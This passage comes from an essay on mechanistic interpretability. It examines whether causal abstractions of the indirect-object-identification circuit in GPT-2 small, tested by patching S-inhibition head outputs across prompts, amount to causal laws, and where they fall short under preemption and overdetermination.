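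For IOI, the small model might have one variable, R, for the repeated name, and answer with the other name. We could match R to the outputs of the S-inhibition heads and test it as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt that repeats "John". R is "John", so the answer should be "Mary".
2. Record the S-inhibition heads' outputs on a prompt that repeats "Mary".
3. Patch these outputs into the first run. R is now "Mary", so the answer should change to "John".
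4. Repeat this with many new pairs of prompts and count how often the prediction is right.

This model is too simple because it has no variable for position. Wang and colleagues reversed only the position information in these heads, and this made GPT-2 small favour the wrong name on average. The simpler model predicts no change, because the repeated name is still the same.

The choice of new prompts determines how demanding the test is. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier studies had done little testing outside the prompt format used to find a circuit. Some of its IOI variants repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. The rule "choose the name that isn't repeated" gives no answer when both names are repeated, so success on these prompts would have to come from something else.

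A causal abstraction that passed tests on new prompts would come closest to a law. It would be short and would predict both ordinary answers and the results of interventions, which is what Woodward requires. But it would hold only for the range of prompts and interventions tested. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that for large models, the match between the abstraction and the model is only approximate in practice. Testing on new prompts also doesn't remove the risk that an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway, as it did in Liu and Chen's experiments.

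Even a perfect abstraction may not show which head caused the answer. In the preemption and overdetermination models, let g be 1 if at least one of a and b is active. Both models then reduce to g = c and y = g, and interchange interventions on c or on the pair {a, b} always give the result these equations predict. "This pair of heads supplies the answer whenever c is active" could therefore be true on every prompt, even if a is a cause by itself on some prompts and only part of a joint cause on others. To tell these prompts apart, we would still need to run the freezing test on each one.
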